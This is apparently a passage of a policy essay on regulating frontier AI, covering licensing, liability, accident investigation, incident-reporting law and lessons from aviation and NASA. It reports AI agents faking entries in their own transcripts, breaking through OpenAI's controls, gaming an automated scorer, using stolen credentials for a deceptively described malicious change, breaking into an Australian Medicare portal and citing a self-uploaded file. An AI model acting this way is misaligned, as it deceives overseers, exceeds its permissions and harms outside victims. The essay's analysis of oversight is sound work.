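One response is to license private experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organisations would compete to develop better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. This would draw on more expertise than a single agency has. But if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, lenient ones may win more business, and the government would need its own expertise to notice. The FAA ran a similar risk when it delegated checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing.

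AISI's work on Astra is evidence that a government can hire capable testers, although its mistaken forecast for Zero Energy suggests that even a skilled regulator should not rely heavily on predictions. The objection is strongest against detailed rules written years ahead and weaker against licensing, because a licensing regulator only has to recognise when the evidence a company supplies is inadequate.

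### Who benefits, and who controls the officials?

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, calls Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his two main complaints, that companies would have to wait for their models to be approved while China moved ahead, and that the largest companies would capture the regulator.

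The queue for review is a problem because new models come out so quickly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared less than three months apart, so a newer model would replace the one under review before a year-long review ended. A deadline for the regulator would help, but if the model were approved automatically when the deadline passed, the burden of proof would move back to the regulator.

Anthropic's proposed thresholds address part of the complaint about regulatory capture, because they would exempt small start-ups. But a company that grew past them would face established rivals with large compliance teams and years of practice in following the rules. Anthropic also proposed rules that would apply to itself, though its interest in them doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Aircraft makers benefit from certification too, since passengers would be less willing to fly without it.

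The danger that officials will abuse a power to block is harder to dismiss. An administration could hold up a company it dislikes and let a friend's company proceed. Amodei would limit the power to the four named dangers and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That protection would probably work only if every order came with written reasons, expired soon and could be appealed quickly in court.

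The June directive shows what happens without such limits. Anthropic lost two products for almost three weeks after a letter that didn't explain the concern. The episode supports the case for a careful statute at least as strongly as it supports critics who warn against giving the government more power, since the government already has a blunt power and has used it. A new law would help only if it also discouraged officials from going back to export controls whenever the new procedure seemed slow.

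### Rivals abroad

American law does not bind Chinese laboratories. Trump says the race with China will have a winner and a loser, and he believes regulation could slow the United States down (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

To slow China as well, Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies with compatible safety standards that would share the chip supply. These measures might preserve the American lead, but they wouldn't make Chinese training runs safer.

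A large market gives a government some power over foreign companies. The EU's rules apply to anyone who sells a model there, wherever they trained it, so an American or Chinese company has to comply or give up its European customers. This works for controlling release but does much less to control training and internal use, because a company can run a dangerous experiment at home without selling anything abroad.

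### Liability and voluntary standards

If AI companies had to pay for the harm they cause, they would have a reason to be careful without any official deciding what careful means. A court rules after the harm has happened, so it doesn't have to predict which dangers matter. Several bills would strengthen this approach, including two listed by Crowell & Moring that would let people sue when an AI agent hacks a computer system. One of the two is from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy. Liability works well for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which had an identifiable victim, a limited loss and a company able to pay.

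Liability works less well for a catastrophe. A company with $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and it faces the same threat of bankruptcy whether the damage is $60 billion or $6 trillion. Victims may also struggle to prove that the company was careless when most of the evidence is on its servers. The nuclear industry faced the problem of damage too large to pay for in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 and continued to rely on licensing for safety.

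Amodei wants companies to face both regulation and liability. He writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that they should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. A company that hoped a safety law would protect it from liability would then lose its main reason to want the law. Companies would also have a reason to deal with dangers the regulator has missed.

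Voluntary standards can be adopted faster than laws. The companies signed the White House Accord about two months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Companies can also change a standard as soon as an accident shows it is inadequate. In response to Amodei's essay, Casar said, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

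Amodei largely agrees, since he argues that one company breaking its commitments is enough to put the public at risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause training, and no government had the power to enforce it.

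## Investigating an accident and reporting it

Investigators can find out why a dangerous experiment went wrong even if no official had the power to stop it. In aviation and spaceflight, they follow much the same steps. They preserve the records before anyone repairs the equipment, then work out what happened and in what order. They look for causes behind the last error, because blaming the person who made it leaves the conditions that led to it unchanged for the next person. They publish their findings so that others can look for the same fault. Someone then has to check whether people carry out the recommendations.

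AI developers can keep unusually detailed records for investigating an accident, because an agent writes down much of its reasoning. But the agent may be able to alter those records. During the July attack on Hugging Face, some agents faked entries in their own transcripts. METR found small trials of this and could not rule out subtler fakes. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

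### Boards that the operator does not control

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, so its investigators might have had to blame their own department. Congress made the board independent in 1974. It has five members, at most three from one political party, and it can compel people to testify and hand over documents. It can't write safety rules, so its investigators never have to judge rules the board wrote.

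The NTSB needs the manufacturer's engineers because they know the aircraft best. They help to collect the facts but don't write the conclusions, and the board keeps lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. Nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. The FAA must answer each recommendation within 90 days, and if it refuses one, the refusal is public.

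NASA set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board within hours of the accident in 2003, under a charter that made the board report to NASA's administrator and rely on NASA staff. After members of Congress objected, the chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, secured the board's independence by getting the charter changed so that it could hire its own investigators and add members. The board fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and knocked a large hole in it, which settled a technical dispute. It then asked why managers had accepted falling foam for so long, and concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

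The board made 15 recommendations for NASA to carry out before the next flight, and a separate group of outside experts checked NASA's work. In 2005 the group found that NASA had not fully met three of the recommendations. NASA launched anyway, and the tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle. NASA then stopped flights for about a year. The outside experts didn't prevent the launch, but they had told everyone beforehand which work was unfinished.

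### Near misses without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to this gap. The FAA pays for it but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's staff remove names from the reports and send out alerts about hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system is good at finding hazards, but it can't measure how common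 they are because people choose what to report.

AI companies could have used something similar in 2026. Other companies' agents reportedly improvised message boards too, so an early alert from one developer might have helped the rest. But there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report might not hide which one sent it. Companies would need protection from penalties as well as anonymity.

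### What METR and Redwood could find out

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. Their inquiry was much smaller than the Columbia board's:

| | Columbia board | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 13 members and more than 120 staff | Three investigators |
| Time | Almost seven months | Six days on the premises |
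| Interviews | More than 200 formal interviews | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Scope | The accident and its causes, including NASA's management | Seven agreed questions, over dates set by OpenAI |
| Publication | Decided by the board | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The comparison is a little unfair, since METR didn't claim to be an accident board and had no legal power to demand anything. It depended on OpenAI's goodwill, which an investigator with the power to compel evidence wouldn't need. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

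OpenAI limited the public version of METR's report to 30 verbatim quotations from agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't check that, but they know that somebody outside OpenAI saw the unredacted version.

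The investigators checked whether the evidence they received was complete. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and tried to trace each one to its author. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. The investigators also used the extra data to correct a mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project, but it was part of some agents' names, usually those of agents that had given work to hundreds of others.

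The analysis is harder to trust, because there was far too much material for three people to read and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attacking agents. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with an innocent description, to a private Hugging Face repository. The AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer wrote that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR found no sign that the reviewers were lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if they were. Using another company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check.

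The inquiry could establish what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down. Its conclusion about the agents' main motive differed from OpenAI's, which suggests that it didn't simply repeat the company's account. But it could not establish why the on-call staff let a run continue on 27 June, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside its scope. It also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how far the damage went or whether the repairs would work. An equivalent inquiry into the Columbia accident would have shown that foam hit the wing, but not why managers had come to accept foam strikes.

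### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period. It traces the first known misuse of the shared software service to 20 April, more than two months before the dates METR examined, and gives exact times for dozens of events. The company's own account is therefore the only one that covers most of the early warnings.

It describes the attack in detail but includes little about people's decisions. It mentions the 27 June advice not to stop the run in a single sentence, without giving a reason. OpenAI usefully admits that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, but does not explain who had the information or what they thought it meant. OpenAI says it is reviewing those processes separately.

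The report includes a promise to decide who may pause work, notify victims and approve a restart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board review the remedies. No outside body has a job like the NTSB's of publishing which remedies are finished.

### Twelve weeks before a warning

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its older records, where it found a case nobody else had noticed. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

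Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in and 34 days after OpenAI had documented it. Until then, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

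On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The notice was still inaccurate when it came. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement of 28 September said the model had retrieved some. A short warning in August, marked as incomplete, would have let the agency close the portal a month earlier.

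The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the break-in until 19 September, nine days after the email. On 18 September, an official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Government agencies may want to keep an accident quiet as much as companies do, which is one reason for an investigator to be independent of both.

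OpenAI now says it will notify victims even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about a later break-in within 48 hours. By the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Punishing a company that reports late could therefore discourage other companies from searching for incidents, unless the penalty for failing to search is larger.

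### What the law makes companies report

Three sets of rules now require some AI companies to report accidents, though New York's starts only in January 2027:

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury after the theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary |
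| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

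The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's law would probably not have required a report on the Medicare case, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI has not described any deception by the agent. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear, because agents broke through OpenAI's controls and tried to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI would be the first to decide whether this materially raised catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, a five-day reporting deadline counted from 12 August would have ended on 17 August. But it is doubtful that the code applied to an unreleased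 model that broke into an Australian website.

None of these rules requires a company to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered, so a prompt report to an office in Sacramento would not have led to the portal in Australia being closed. The Australian government is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome.

Aviation defines incidents more simply. US airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of certain events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. An AI rule could likewise list events to report, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, so that no one has to make a judgement about catastrophe.

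### Voluntary disclosure

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites. They found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face episode as a security incident, which has an established procedure, but it treated the wiki posts more like a research finding.

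On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases have no deadline. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

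OpenAI released six reports with the framework. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, in which a model couldn't find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. The Medicare break-in was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. Still, the reports describe small failures that would otherwise have stayed inside the company, and other developers can now test for them.

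### Protecting people who speak up

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of the rules, but a dangerous AI experiment may not break any. SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a shared software service might have to rely on older laws. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

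In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after the reports. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) now bans retaliation and lets staff raise concerns anonymously. The policy's effect depends heavily on whether staff believe it. Pilots report safety problems to NASA rather than to their regulator, the FAA, for the same reason.

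Whistleblower protection would probably not have helped with the warning that OpenAI missed in May, since nobody seems to have silenced the team that saw the agents' message board. An easy way to report something odd and a person with a duty to respond would have been more useful.

### Do small accidents serve as warnings?

Some people hope that AI will produce "warning shots", accidents bad enough to change behaviour but too small to be catastrophic. Madsen and Desai (2010) found evidence that organisations learn this way. Companies and agencies that launch rockets learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly.

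Organisations learn less reliably from near misses than from accidents. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. When luck alone had saved the mission, participants rated the manager almost as highly as when nothing had gone wrong. In a study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses that were plainly dangerous, but not after near misses that lacked a clear sign of danger. NASA responded similarly to eroded O-rings and falling foam on space shuttle flights.

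OpenAI's record in 2026 fits this pattern. The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face led only to a narrow repair. The attack itself led OpenAI to extend its monitoring, pause some of its training and search its old records, but only once there was an outside victim that had already made the attack public.

Warnings may also become rarer as models improve, especially if developers train a model until the visible signs of a problem disappear but its cause remains. A long period without warnings would then be hard to interpret.

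The optimists' best reply is that people can choose how much they learn from an accident. Other airlines learned nothing from the near miss before the TWA crash because nobody was responsible for telling them about it. A reporting system now passes on such warnings, and outside investigators can show that an odd event is a clear sign of danger. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's changes will last, because most of its new rules were less than six months old at the end of 2026. NASA reformed its safety organisation after Challenger but lost Columbia 17 years later.
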